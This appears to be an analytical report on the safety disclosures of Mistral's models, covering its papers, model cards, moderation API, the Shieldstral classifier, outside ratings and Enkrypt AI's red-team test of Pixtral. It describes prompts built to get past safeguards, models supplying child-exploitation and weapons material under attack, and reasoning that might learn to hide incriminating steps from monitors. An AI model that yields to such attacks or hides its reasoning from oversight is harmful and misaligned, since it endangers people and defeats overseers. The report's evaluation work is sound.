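| Checklist item | Mixtral 8x7B | Pixtral 12B | Magistral | Voxtral | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | General use; no advice against any use | Charts, documents and other images; no advice against any use | Maths, code and science; lower scores outside English | Speech tasks; recordings up to 40 minutes; error rates by language | Devices with limited memory; some faults met in training |
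| Refusal training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Refusal results | None | None | None | None | None |
| Bias and toxicity results | Two bias tests of the base model | None | None | None | None |
| Dangerous capabilities | None | None | None | None | None |
| Red-teaming and outside testing | Outside ratings of answer quality only | Outside ratings of answer quality only | None | None | None |
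| Safeguards supplied | None | None | None | None | None |
| Reasons for judging the release acceptable | None | None | None | Only performance reasons for choosing a version | Only performance reasons for choosing a version |

The table covers only the papers, and Mistral may have done or published more on safety elsewhere. For example, its December blog post on Mixtral warned that without a moderating prompt, the model would follow any instruction. The paper published a month later describes which experts tend to process the indentation in Python code, but it omits this warning.

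A keyword search would make these papers seem to discuss safety more than they do. *Magistral* uses "bias" only in a statistical sense, such as a training method's tendency to favour answers of a certain length. In *Voxtral*, "fairness" comes up because Mistral left Arabic, on which every model had done badly, out of an average. "Alignment" can mean matching speech to text, staying close to an earlier version of a model, or making answers that users like better.

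### The bias tests of Mixtral

The Mixtral paper gives the figures behind the two bias tests that Mistral had summarised in its blog post. The BBQ questions test whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, including age, disability, nationality and religion. Mistral AI reports that Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly and Llama 2 70B 51.5%, and presents this as less bias. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of bias, because some of the questions contain the information needed to answer them and a model can score higher just by reading better. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the 44% of answers that Mixtral got wrong followed stereotypes or went against them, or whether the errors were concentrated in one category, such as disability.

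BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings across five domains. For each domain, Mistral reports the average sentiment score and the spread of the scores, and it treats a wide spread as a sign of bias.

| BOLD domain | Llama 2 70B, average (spread) | Mixtral, average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.293 (0.073) | 0.323 (0.045) |
| Profession | 0.218 (0.073) | 0.243 (0.087) |
| Religious ideology | 0.188 (0.133) | 0.144 (0.089) |
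| Political ideology | 0.149 (0.140) | 0.186 (0.146) |
| Race | 0.232 (0.049) | 0.232 (0.052) |

Mixtral wrote more positively than Llama 2 in three of the five domains, as positively about race, and less positively about religion. The spread of its scores was narrower for gender and religion but slightly wider for the other three domains. Mistral claims a lower spread without qualification in the caption to these results, but describes the variances as similar in the main text, which fits the numbers better.

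Mistral also claims in the introduction that the instruct model "demonstrates reduced biases", but the paper has no figures to support this. Its results are only for the base model, which Mistral then trained on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers to make the instruct model.

A model could do well on both tests and still behave very badly. BBQ and BOLD measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything hateful, whereas Röttger's examples from Mistral 7B were responses to prompts that encouraged it to argue for discrimination. A model can decline to guess on BBQ and still write that argument when told to. BOLD is also entirely in English, while Mistral was promoting Mixtral's results in French, German, Spanish and Italian.

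### How Mistral trained Magistral

Mistral's June 2025 paper *Magistral* covers two models. Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 and did not release Magistral Medium's weights. It then used Magistral Medium's written solutions to help train Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights that anyone can download under the Apache 2.0 licence.

The main method was reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rastogi and colleagues used only problems whose answers a program can check. Maths problems had a final number or expression as the answer, and code problems had a set of tests that the submitted program must pass.

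The researchers started with about 699,000 maths problems and removed proofs, multi-part problems and incomplete problems, which left 501,000. To find problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, they had an older model, Mistral Large 2, attempt each one 16 times, and dropped those it never solved or solved too often. Using only this fairly weak model would have meant discarding many hard problems as unsolvable, so they trained a stronger model on the first selection and used it to grade the whole collection again. They finally kept 38,000 maths problems and added 35,000 programming problems.

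The training algorithm was a modified version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward r minus the group's average reward μ. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1.0, and the other six are wrong and earn 0.1. The average is 0.325, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.675 and each wrong one −0.225. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. To keep a single update from changing the model too much, the algorithm calculates the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing the probability further once that ratio leaves a set range.

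Mistral made five changes to GRPO:

- **No KL penalty.** The original algorithm deducts a penalty, called the KL divergence, that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Mistral removed it because the model moved a long way regardless, and keeping the reference copy running cost computing power.
- **Equal weight for every token.** In the original, each answer counts equally, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. Mistral divides by the total length of all answers in the group instead.
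- **Different scaling of the advantage.** The original divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which can give extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. Mistral scales it across a larger batch of answers. When it compared the alternatives, however, it found no significant difference in the results.
- **More room for unlikely tokens.** Mistral raised the upper limit on the probability ratio to between 1.26 and 1.28. With a limit of 1.27, a token with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.27% before the encouragement stops, whereas a token at 50% can reach 63.5%. A tight limit therefore holds back rare steps in particular, and one of these may be the idea that solves the problem.
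- **No uniform groups.** When all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so Mistral leaves these groups out.

The reward had four parts. The first was for format, which required the answer to begin with a marked section of reasoning and present the result in a fixed way. An answer that followed these rules scored 0.1, and one that broke them scored zero and received no further grading. The second part added 0.9 for a correct answer. For code, this meant passing 20 randomly chosen tests, each limited to four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory. The third part deducted up to 0.1 from answers close to the maximum length.

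The last part was a bonus of 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. Mistral added it because early versions mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. To train the model to stay in one language, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages.

The method greatly improved maths scores. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, Mistral Medium 3 averaged 26.8% over 64 runs and Magistral Medium averaged 73.6%. Mistral calls this a boost of nearly 50%, meaning percentage points, since the score almost tripled. When Mistral took the most common answer from 64 attempts, Mistral Medium 3 scored 43.4% and Magistral Medium scored 90.0%. Magistral Small, the downloadable model, averaged 70.7%.

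### Did the reasoning training change refusals?

Mistral started Magistral Medium from the instruct version of Mistral Medium 3. The new training used only maths and code problems, and no part of the reward concerned harm, so if the starting model refused some harmful requests, nothing rewarded it for continuing to do so. Mistral had also removed the KL penalty, which would have penalised the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Any refusals may have weakened as a result, or they may have survived, since none of the problems required the model to answer a harmful request.

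Rastogi and colleagues did check whether the training had damaged other abilities:

| Ability | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using outside software tools | Mistral's internal test | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Following instructions | IFEval, in Mistral's corrected version | 86.8 | 87.4 |

The model also improved at questions about images, although the training had used only text. Its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, rose by 5 points to 70%. So many abilities survived that refusals may have too, but this is weak evidence. A model that has become better at following instructions may also follow harmful ones more readily. Training can also affect safety unpredictably, as it did with the two Zephyr models, which differed greatly in safety after nearly identical training.

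Running SimpleSafetyTests before and after training would have been a direct check, with only 200 responses to mark. For comparison, Mistral had run the AIME problems 64 times.

People who download Magistral Small know even less, because the scores for tool use and instruction-following are for Magistral Medium. When Mistral fine-tuned Magistral Small on written solutions, it included 10% general instruction examples to preserve the model's other abilities. Some of these examples may have been refusals, but Mistral doesn't describe them.

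### What the model writes while it reasons

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It might work out how to carry out a crime in that reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. Anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning, and a deployer has to decide whether to show it to users, filter it or hide it. *Magistral* gives no results for harmful content in the reasoning and no advice on this decision.

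Magistral's training placed almost no constraints on the content of its reasoning. The reward depended on whether the reasoning was present and on the length and language of the whole answer. The system prompt calls the reasoning an "inner monologue" and tells the model to be as casual and as long as it wants. Mistral found that this instruction made the model explore more varied solutions.

The language bonus makes the reasoning easier to inspect, because a French deployer can read how the model handled a French question. Mistral introduced the bonus for users' convenience, and it may have reduced accuracy. Magistral Medium scored between 4.3 and 9.9 percentage points lower on translated versions of the AIME than on the English one, although the original model had a similar gap. Readable reasoning is only useful for oversight if it reflects how the model reaches its answers, which Mistral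 did not test.

For one of the three sample answers about images in *Magistral*, Mistral showed the model a photograph of a crinkled leaf and asked for the cause. The options included "I don't know and I don't want to guess". In its reasoning, the model rejected this option as invalid because the task was to find the cause, and it chose a condition without a pathogen. A single example proves little, but the reward would encourage this habit, because an admission of ignorance in the right format earns the same 0.1 as a wrong guess, and a guess might also earn the other 0.9. Guessing is harmless in a maths contest but less so if someone asks about a symptom or a medicine. Mistral reports no test of whether the model admits uncertainty, though one would have been worth running.

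Mistral continued to leave the reasoning largely ungraded in its next generation of small models. *Ministral 3* reports that Mistral filtered out training examples whose written reasoning had poor formatting, repetition or unwanted changes of language, but doesn't mention filtering for harm. In the last stage of training, another model chose the better answer from each pair. Mistral removed the reasoning before this comparison, so harmful reasoning could not count against an answer.

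There is a safety argument for doing this. A model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave out the incriminating parts while still acting on them, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting problems. Mistral doesn't give this or any other reason. A deployer still cannot assume that a polite final answer comes with harmless reasoning.

### Better at science and code, with no test for misuse

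Magistral Medium improved on Mistral Medium 3 in coding and science as well as maths. Its score rose from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 59.6% to 70.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Neither test measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon, but both involve skills that such tasks require. Even if Mistral had tested Mistral Medium 3 for dangerous capabilities, the results would therefore not have been a reliable guide to Magistral Medium.

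Mistral could have argued in the Magistral paper that the marginal risk of releasing Magistral Small was low, but it did not, even though it had already collected most of the figures it needed. DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, so anyone looking for a capable reasoning model to misuse already had one. Mistral's own comparison shows R1 ahead on most tests, including AIME 2024 (79.8%), LiveCodeBench (65.9%) and GPQA (71.5%). The argument would have had to account for Magistral Small being far smaller than R1, and so able to run on much cheaper hardware.

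### How Mistral chose which version to release

*Voxtral* and *Ministral 3* describe how Mistral chose between versions of a model, which is the closest these papers come to giving reasons for a release. The reasons all concern performance.

Voxtral's training ended with preference alignment. The model generated two answers to a question about a recording, and a reward model ranked them using the transcript. *Voxtral* states that the reward model could judge meaning, style and factual coherence. To measure the effect, Mistral had another model judge whether answers were correct and helpful. For Voxtral Mini, the smaller model, the share judged correct and helpful rose from 83.5% to 85.6%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of the second figure over ten rounds of judging (3.8 points). Mistral also found fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) in informal "vibe checks", and released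 the preference-aligned version.

For Voxtral Small, the extra training stage raised the share of helpful answers from 86.6% to 88.3%, but it also raised transcription errors in short English recordings from 6.31% to 6.50% of words, so Mistral released the version without it. That is a sensible choice for a company selling transcription, but developers often use this kind of training to teach refusals too. Mistral doesn't report whether the two versions differed in what they refused, so people who downloaded Voxtral Small can't tell whether it refuses less than the other version would have.

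*Voxtral*'s tables of transcription errors contain some information about unequal treatment. On one multilingual test, Voxtral Small got 3.4% of words wrong in English, 4.0% in French, 7.7% in Hindi and 13.4% in Arabic. On another test it got 62% wrong in Arabic, though the competing models also did badly. A hospital could learn more from these results than from many safety sections, because they show that the model was unsuitable for transcribing conversations with Arabic-speaking patients. Mistral also found that models trained only on artificial voices struggled with real speech, especially accented speech, so it added recordings of real speakers. The paper gives no error rates by accent, sex or age, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

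Mistral made the Ministral 3 models from a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1, by repeatedly removing the parts that contributed least and training what was left to imitate the original. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Mistral reports scores of 79.3% for the large model, 74.9% for the version with 14 billion weights and 59.2% for the one with 3 billion. The original model's refusals might also partly survive this process, but Mistral gives no corresponding figures for them. Such figures would be particularly useful for small models, which often run on a user's own device without a hosted filter.

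*Ministral 3* describes a broader reward than *Magistral*. The reasoning models trained first on maths, code and visual problems, then on general requests, where another model graded each answer against criteria such as response quality and faithfulness to the request. The criteria may also have included harmlessness, but the paper doesn't mention it, and being faithful to a harmful request means not refusing it. Mistral then used preference training to improve the models' conversation and measured the result on what it calls alignment benchmarks, which test the quality of chat answers. The smallest reasoning model did not improve significantly on these benchmarks, but Mistral released the preference-trained version anyway because people preferred its answers in an internal evaluation.

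### Did more open papers contain more safety information?

*Magistral* describes Mistral's methods in unusual detail but contains no safety results. The paper is 23 pages long, compared with 13 for Mixtral's, and includes the equations, the full system prompt and the number of problems left after each round of filtering. It also describes experiments that failed. In one, Mistral gave programs partial credit for passing some of their tests. Training went faster and discarded far fewer answers, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. The Mixtral paper includes two bias tests, although it contains almost nothing about how Mistral built its training data.

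*Pixtral 12B* has the same imbalance. Agrawal and colleagues showed that small details of a test can greatly change its result. Llama 3.2 11B, a competing model from Meta, scored 14.8% on a set of chart questions when its answers had to match the required format exactly, and 78.5% under the most lenient marking, which accepted even some wrong answers. The researchers therefore published their test prompts and evaluation code so that others could repeat the comparison. Refusal rates also depend on such details, as the different results for Mistral 7B's safety prompt had shown, but Mistral had never published the 175 unsafe requests behind its own figure.

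The researchers also built a new test for Pixtral from 92 conversations about charts, tables, PDF pages, diagrams and a few other images. Another model marked the answers for correctness and completeness. None of the five categories covered harmful requests, and a refusal would have scored badly. The prompts in some other tests barred the model from calling a question unanswerable. This is reasonable when every question has a known answer, but it means those tests can't measure whether the model admits that a picture is too unclear to read. An image model also needs separate safety tests, because a user can write a harmful request inside a picture, and a model that refuses the typed version may not refuse the one in the picture.

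*Magistral* reports no test of dangerous capabilities, either on the released model or on a version with the refusals trained away. OpenAI reported testing such a version of gpt-oss, another open-weight reasoning model from the summer of 2025. But OpenAI was the exception among leading developers, and a much richer company, so it would be harsh to fault Mistral alone for not doing the same. The lack of a refusal rate is harder to excuse, because publishing one is much easier and Mistral had done so in October 2023, when it was a few months old and had released one model.

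## What do Mistral's model pages tell users about safety, and which filters does it supply?

Most people who download a model read its Hugging Face card, and perhaps Mistral's documentation site, rather than a technical report. Mistral's papers from Mixtral to Ministral 3 don't mention refusal training. The web pages contain more safety information than the papers about the older models, but very little about the newer ones.

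### The notice on the model cards

After the criticism of September 2023, Mistral wrote a notice that the instruct model has no moderation mechanisms. In a copy from June 2026, this notice is still the entire "Limitations" section of Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* has the same text with the model's name changed.

The notice fits Mixtral less well. It describes the instruct model as a "quick demonstration", but Mistral trained that model in two stages. The card also omits the more useful warning from the December 2023 blog post, that the model follows any instruction unless a prompt restricts it. Other parts of the card are out of date. It still says that Hugging Face's software cannot load the model yet, although the code for loading it appears directly below. A copy of the page from August 2026 lists about 622,000 downloads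 in the previous month, and many of those users may have seen no safety information beyond the card.

Mistral's later flagship models don't have the notice. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025) reproduces much of Mistral's card for its December 2025 model, including three known limitations, none of them about harm: dedicated reasoning models can do better at strict reasoning, specialised vision models can do better with images, and the model's 675 billion weights make it hard to run. NVIDIA adds its own advice that developers do further testing and address "unforeseen product misuse".

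Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the card for a model released in April 2026, has no limitations section. The word "safety" appears once, as a setting with the value "neutral" in a configuration file for Mistral's coding agent. Mistral does update its cards when it learns of a performance problem. It uses this one to warn that an error in another configuration file had made the model worse at long texts, and tells people to switch to the corrected file.

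The table compares the cards of four models. The Large 3 column follows NVIDIA's reproduction, and the limit for Magistral Small comes from NVIDIA's *Magistral Small 2506*.

| Field | Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | Magistral Small (2025) | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Mistral Medium 3.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested use | Demonstration of fine-tuning | Reasoning in many languages | Assistants, long documents, scientific and business work | Chat, reasoning, coding and agents |
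| Stated limits | No moderation mechanisms | Performance may fall beyond 40,000 tokens | Three, on performance and hardware | None |
| Safety notice | Yes | Not confirmed | None from Mistral | None |
| Safety test results | None | Not confirmed | None | None |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT, with exceptions for companies with large revenue |

Mistral advertises strong adherence to system prompts for Large 3 and Medium 3.5, and writes that Medium 3.5 can follow instructions "to the letter". This helps deployers who write sensible rules into the system prompt, but it may equally help someone whose system prompt asks for harmful answers. The cards include no information about how the models respond to such prompts.

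### "Not tuned for safety"

Mistral was blunter on its documentation site, where in October 2025 the page of downloadable models began by stating that both the base and the instruct models "are not tuned for safety". Mistral explained that it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. Anyone who wanted "safer models" could follow its guardrailing tutorial.

The download table on that page listed 32 entries, from the original Mistral 7B to the Magistral Small and Voxtral models of July 2025, so the statement answers a question that the Magistral and Voxtral papers left open. It is also clearer than the notice on the cards, because "no moderation mechanisms" could mean only that the download doesn't include a separate filter, whereas "not tuned" refers to the training itself.

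One sentence can't describe 32 downloads very precisely, though. Mistral 7B's instruct model, for example, refused some harmful questions even without a safety prompt, and deployers can't learn from the statement how often each model refuses. People who went straight to Hugging Face could also miss the statement.

By October 2026 the page had become Mistral AI's *Models Overview*, which doesn't include the statement. Mistral may have begun training its models to refuse and removed a sentence that was no longer true, or it may just have redesigned the page. Large 3 and Medium 3.5 came out after the October 2025 copy, so that copy doesn't cover them. Someone deploying Medium 3.5 in 2026 could therefore learn less from the model pages about the model's refusal training than someone deploying Magistral Small could a year earlier.

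### Does Mistral assign safety to the deployers of Medium 3.5?

ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms and policies, attributes to the Medium 3.5 model card a sentence stating that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". The sentence does not appear on the Hugging Face card or in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), the documentation page that ConductAtlas tracks.

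According to a note in ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, the discrepancy arose because ConductAtlas had paraphrased a truncated document and inferred who was responsible partly from what cards for open-weight models usually contain. The text it captured from the same page in August 2026 has only two sentences, one describing the model's purpose and the other beginning with its licence.

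The quotation should therefore not be attributed to Mistral. It is close to Arthur Mensch's 2023 argument that application developers are responsible for safety, so it may be a fair guess at the company's view. But a firm that cited it in a risk assessment would be relying on a sentence that isn't on Mistral's pages. The Hugging Face card mentions only two restrictions on use, both in the licence: exceptions for companies with large revenue, and a clause against infringing other people's rights, including intellectual property.

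### The optional safety prompt

Deployers who want safeguards have to add them. Mistral has offered a safety prompt, a hosted moderation service and, since August 2026, a downloadable classifier called Shieldstral.

Mistral's API offers the four-sentence safety prompt from the Mistral 7B paper as an option. When a developer sets `safe_prompt` to true, Mistral's server puts the text before the conversation. No separate program checks the request or the answer, so the prompt's effect depends on how well the model follows it.

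On its *Safe Prompt* page, Mistral AI claims that "our models" decline every question in a set of adversarial prompts when this text is in place. The page doesn't give the number of questions or list the models Mistral tested. Its examples are answers from Mistral 7B and Mistral Large to the Linux question from the paper. That question is harmless, so the answers give no evidence about how the models handle harmful requests.

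In February 2025 Mistral AI still presented the prompt as a current feature. By July 2026 it had marked the prompt as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it, and recommended its newer guardrails instead. The page still explains how to use a chat model as its own moderator. With the example prompt, the model labels a text as physical harm, economic harm, fraud or "not moderated". Economic harm includes gambling and payday lending, and fraud includes plagiarism, so developers would need to adapt the categories to their products. An earlier version of the documentation, which Quetzalcoatl-homotopy quoted on Hugging Face, gave the precision and recall from the Mistral 7B paper, but the July 2026 version gives no figures.

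People who run downloaded models can't use the API option, but they can copy the four sentences into their own system prompt. The page has no test results for newer open-weight models, so they would have to test the prompt themselves.

### The moderation API

In November 2024 Mistral launched a hosted moderation classifier. The software around a chatbot sends it a message and receives a score for each content category. A higher score means a more likely match, and the developer sets the score above which the software acts.

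Mistral AI offered one version of the service for single texts and another for conversations, which judges the latest message in the context of earlier ones. For example, "How much should I take?" is alarming after a message about suicide but not after one about vitamin tablets. Mistral trained the classifier particularly on 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and the main western European languages.

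At launch there were nine categories. By August 2026, Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* listed eleven:

- sexual content
- hate and discrimination
- violence and threats
- dangerous behaviour
- criminal activity
- self-harm
- detailed or tailored medical advice
- detailed or tailored financial advice
- detailed or tailored legal advice
- personal identifying information
- jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's rules

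The classifier has no separate category for chemical or biological weapons, so it would have to catch such a request as dangerous, criminal or violent. The advice categories also conflict with some uses that Mistral promotes. The company recommended Mistral Small 3 as a base for legal and medical models, and a deployer building one would have to switch off the category for that kind of advice.

Mistral published accuracy results for the launch version as the area under the precision-recall curve. This single number summarizes, across thresholds from strict to lenient, what share of the classifier's flags are right (precision) and what share of violations it catches (recall). The measure is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a deployer will get at the threshold they use. Mistral used an internal test set both for these results and for choosing its default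 thresholds, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. It warns that developers may need to recalibrate rules that rely on the classifier's scores when the classifier is updated.

Mistral recommends a newer option, custom guardrails, which builds this check into the request to the chat model. If a developer sets the threshold for sexual content at 0.1, for example, a request that scores 0.3 produces an error message and never reaches the model. Another setting blocks requests when the moderation service itself fails. The documentation implies that the chat model would otherwise answer them unchecked.

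Custom guardrails check only the user's request, but a harmless-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer. A developer who wants to check answers too has to call the moderation service separately. Mistral AI's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API* shows one way to do this. The chat model writes several answers, the classifier scores them, and the program ranks them by their worst category score. The user receives the answer with the lowest score. If that score reaches the threshold, the user instead receives a fixed apology, which looks like a refusal even though the chat model answered every time.

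### A safe system and a safe model

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses its AILuminate benchmark to test chatbots on 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified advice. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the November 2024 version of Mistral Large an overall grade of "Very Good" on the French edition. That grade applies to the model combined with output moderation, which matters when reading it as a safety result.

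MLCommons grades systems against a reference system built from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many violating responses as the reference system. The limit is 4.9% of responses for hate and 15.1% for weapons of mass destruction, which implies that the reference system gave violating responses to about 30% of the prompts about those weapons. These are the limits for the grade, not Mistral's scores, but they show that a "Very Good" system can still give a fair number of violating responses. The prompts imitate users with little or moderate knowledge, and MLCommons cautions that doing well on them doesn't prove a system safe.

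The rating applies to Mistral Large and its output filter together. The page gives no result for the model without the filter, so readers can't tell how much of the safety came from the model. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, if the model alone gave 20 violating answers and the filter stopped 18 of them, the system would fail 2% of the time and the weights on their own would fail 20% of the time. A different model that failed 2% of the time without a filter would get the same result.

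This is a practical problem because Mistral published the weights of this version of Mistral Large under a research licence, and people who download them don't get the output moderation that helped earn the grade.

### Why an API filter says little about downloaded weights

Custom guardrails work only on requests to Mistral's own service. A company that runs the weights itself can still send text to the moderation API, but doing so shares its users' messages with Mistral. Many companies download a model to keep such data in-house.

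Testing a model on Mistral's servers can also make the downloadable weights seem safer than they are. When Mistral launched the moderation API, it was already using the same service in its chatbot, Le Chat, which later ran on Medium 3.5. If the filter was still active, a company that tested Medium 3.5 there before downloading it may have seen the filter block a harmful request that the downloaded model could answer.

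Mistral's documentation made it easy to mistake moderation for a feature of the model. A copy of the Medium 3.5 page that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026 lists moderation and text to speech among the features. The model produces only text, so the list evidently covered Mistral's whole platform. ConductAtlas nevertheless describes the moderation services as ways to access the model.

### How Shieldstral works

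Shieldstral, which Mistral released on 4 August 2026, suits downloaded models much better. It has three billion weights, runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and is available under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that it runs on the user's own hardware without a Mistral API key, so a hospital or bank could filter messages without sending them to an outside service.

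The moderation API has fixed categories, whereas deployers write Shieldstral's rules in ordinary language. Mistral AI argues in *Introducing Shieldstral* that no single set of categories can be right for every use, since a text that is fine in a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental health platform. Unsuitable rules can also hinder legitimate work. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* mentions a medical physicist who called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear".

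Each request to Shieldstral has three parts. The instruction sets the context and the level of strictness, and can define what counts as unsafe. The query is one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The document is the material to judge, which can be a user's message, a model's answer, both, or an image with or without text.

Like other language models, Shieldstral assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Shieldstral*, the technical report by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), explains that the program ignores all of them except "yes" and "no" and calculates the score s from their log-probabilities z:

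s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Since exp turns a log-probability back into a probability, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Mistral flags anything above 0.5, meaning "yes" was more likely than "no". A deployer who worries more about missed violations than false alarms can set a lower threshold.

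Mistral calls the score calibrated, which strictly would mean that about 75% of the items scoring 0.75 break the rule. The main results are F1 scores at a fixed threshold, which don't measure calibration, so deployers would need to check the score on their own data before treating it as a literal probability.

### The training data

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples. Of these, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were texts and questions written by another language model, and 4.5 million involved images.

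The public datasets used different definitions of harm and different labeling schemes, so the researchers converted everything into the same three-part format with a yes or no answer. They varied the wording of instructions and questions so that the classifier would not depend on particular phrases. They also used strict instructions for datasets of attempts to trick a model and lenient ones for datasets about answer quality.

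The classifier's training data pairs the same text with different questions to teach it to apply a specific rule. One example text urges someone to set a building on fire while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is yes when the question is about encouraging physical violence, but no when it is about a related harm that the text doesn't contain. A classifier that had only learned to recognise unpleasant content would answer yes to both.

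Public datasets contain few such fine distinctions, so the researchers had a language model create more. It took a harmless text and rewrote it to break one rule but not a similar one, then wrote a question about each. In a validation test on detailed categories, this had a large effect:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for safety | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
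| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Blend of three versions | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Trained on public data alone, Shieldstral was usually right when it flagged something but missed more than half of the violations. With the generated data, it missed fewer violations, but nearly a quarter of its flags were wrong. Mistral got a better balance by blending the weights of these two versions with a small share of its ordinary Ministral instruct model, though the blend still missed about one violation in seven.

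### How good are the results?

The scores that Mistral published with Shieldstral come from its own tests, and The Decoder reports them without repeating the tests. Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks and 83.8% on images, where the next-best classifier, OmniGuard, scored 77.6%. On unfamiliar rules it scored 91.3%. Two other classifiers that also accept new rules did slightly better there:

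| Classifier | Weights | Text, F1 | Unfamiliar rules, F1 | Writes out reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.9% | 91.3% | No |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 billion | 83.3% | 91.8% | Only for unfamiliar rules |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 20 billion | 84.9% | 94.1% | Yes |

Calvi and colleagues attribute OpenAI's lead partly to the size of its model. Size can't explain much of NVIDIA's small lead, because Nemotron is only slightly larger than Shieldstral. Both rival models reason before they answer on this test, which takes more time and computing power per message. Shieldstral's single-word answer is a reasonable compromise for a busy service, though a deployer with few messages and high stakes might prefer the slower method.

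To keep the test of unfamiliar rules separate from the training, the researchers designed new categories and used different language models to write and check the texts. But 10 of the 12 broad groups have a loose counterpart in the training data, so the subjects are less new than the categories. The researchers also removed examples whose labels didn't match the checking model's, which probably excluded borderline cases and made the test easier.

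The 91.3% result also doesn't show how often Shieldstral would flag ordinary messages, because both texts in each pair are harmful. One breaks the rule, and the other breaks a similar rule. The text benchmarks are more useful for this, and they include XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests, which outsiders had used on Mistral 7B in 2023. Mistral used both to test its filter, but none of its five papers from Mixtral to Ministral 3 reports either test for the chat models.

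Flexible rules also raise running costs. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used Shieldstral to apply the rules of the social network Bluesky, which it divided into ten kinds of harm. It ran the classifier ten times on every post, once for each kind, with the full policy in the instruction each time. A deployer could ask one general question instead, but would then learn only whether a post broke a rule, not which one.

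Shieldstral can also recognise refusals, because its training included questions about whether an assistant had declined a request. A deployer could estimate Medium 3.5's refusal rate in an afternoon by sending it a few hundred harmful requests and having Shieldstral check each answer. An August 2026 copy of the Medium 3.5 card on Hugging Face gives no refusal rate and doesn't mention Shieldstral.

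## What have outside testers and raters found?

Mistral gives no refusal rate for Medium 3.5, but outside testers have sent harmful requests to several Mistral models and tallied the responses. Other organisations rate the company itself, mainly on what it publishes. Test results and ratings can differ, because a developer could rate well on disclosure by publishing very poor test results in full, or badly by providing no documentation for a well-behaved model.

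### Enkrypt AI's test of Pixtral

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral 12B, which Mistral first released by torrent, and the February 2025 version of Pixtral Large. Both models read images as well as text. Mistral's own paper on Pixtral 12B contained no safety tests.

Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It designed them to get past a model's safeguards and converted each one into a combination of image and text. Human reviewers helped judge the answers. The attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer, averaged 68% and was 90% for the weapons prompts.

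Both models produce only text, so the child exploitation results concern written material, such as advice on grooming, not images. In the one example Enkrypt printed, with most of the text blacked out, both models supplied the material and added that it was illegal or meant for prevention. Enkrypt counted such answers as failures, which seems right, since a disclaimer doesn't stop anyone from using the material.

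These percentages can't be compared with the 2023 refusal results, because those researchers made harmful requests directly, while Enkrypt tried to trick the models.

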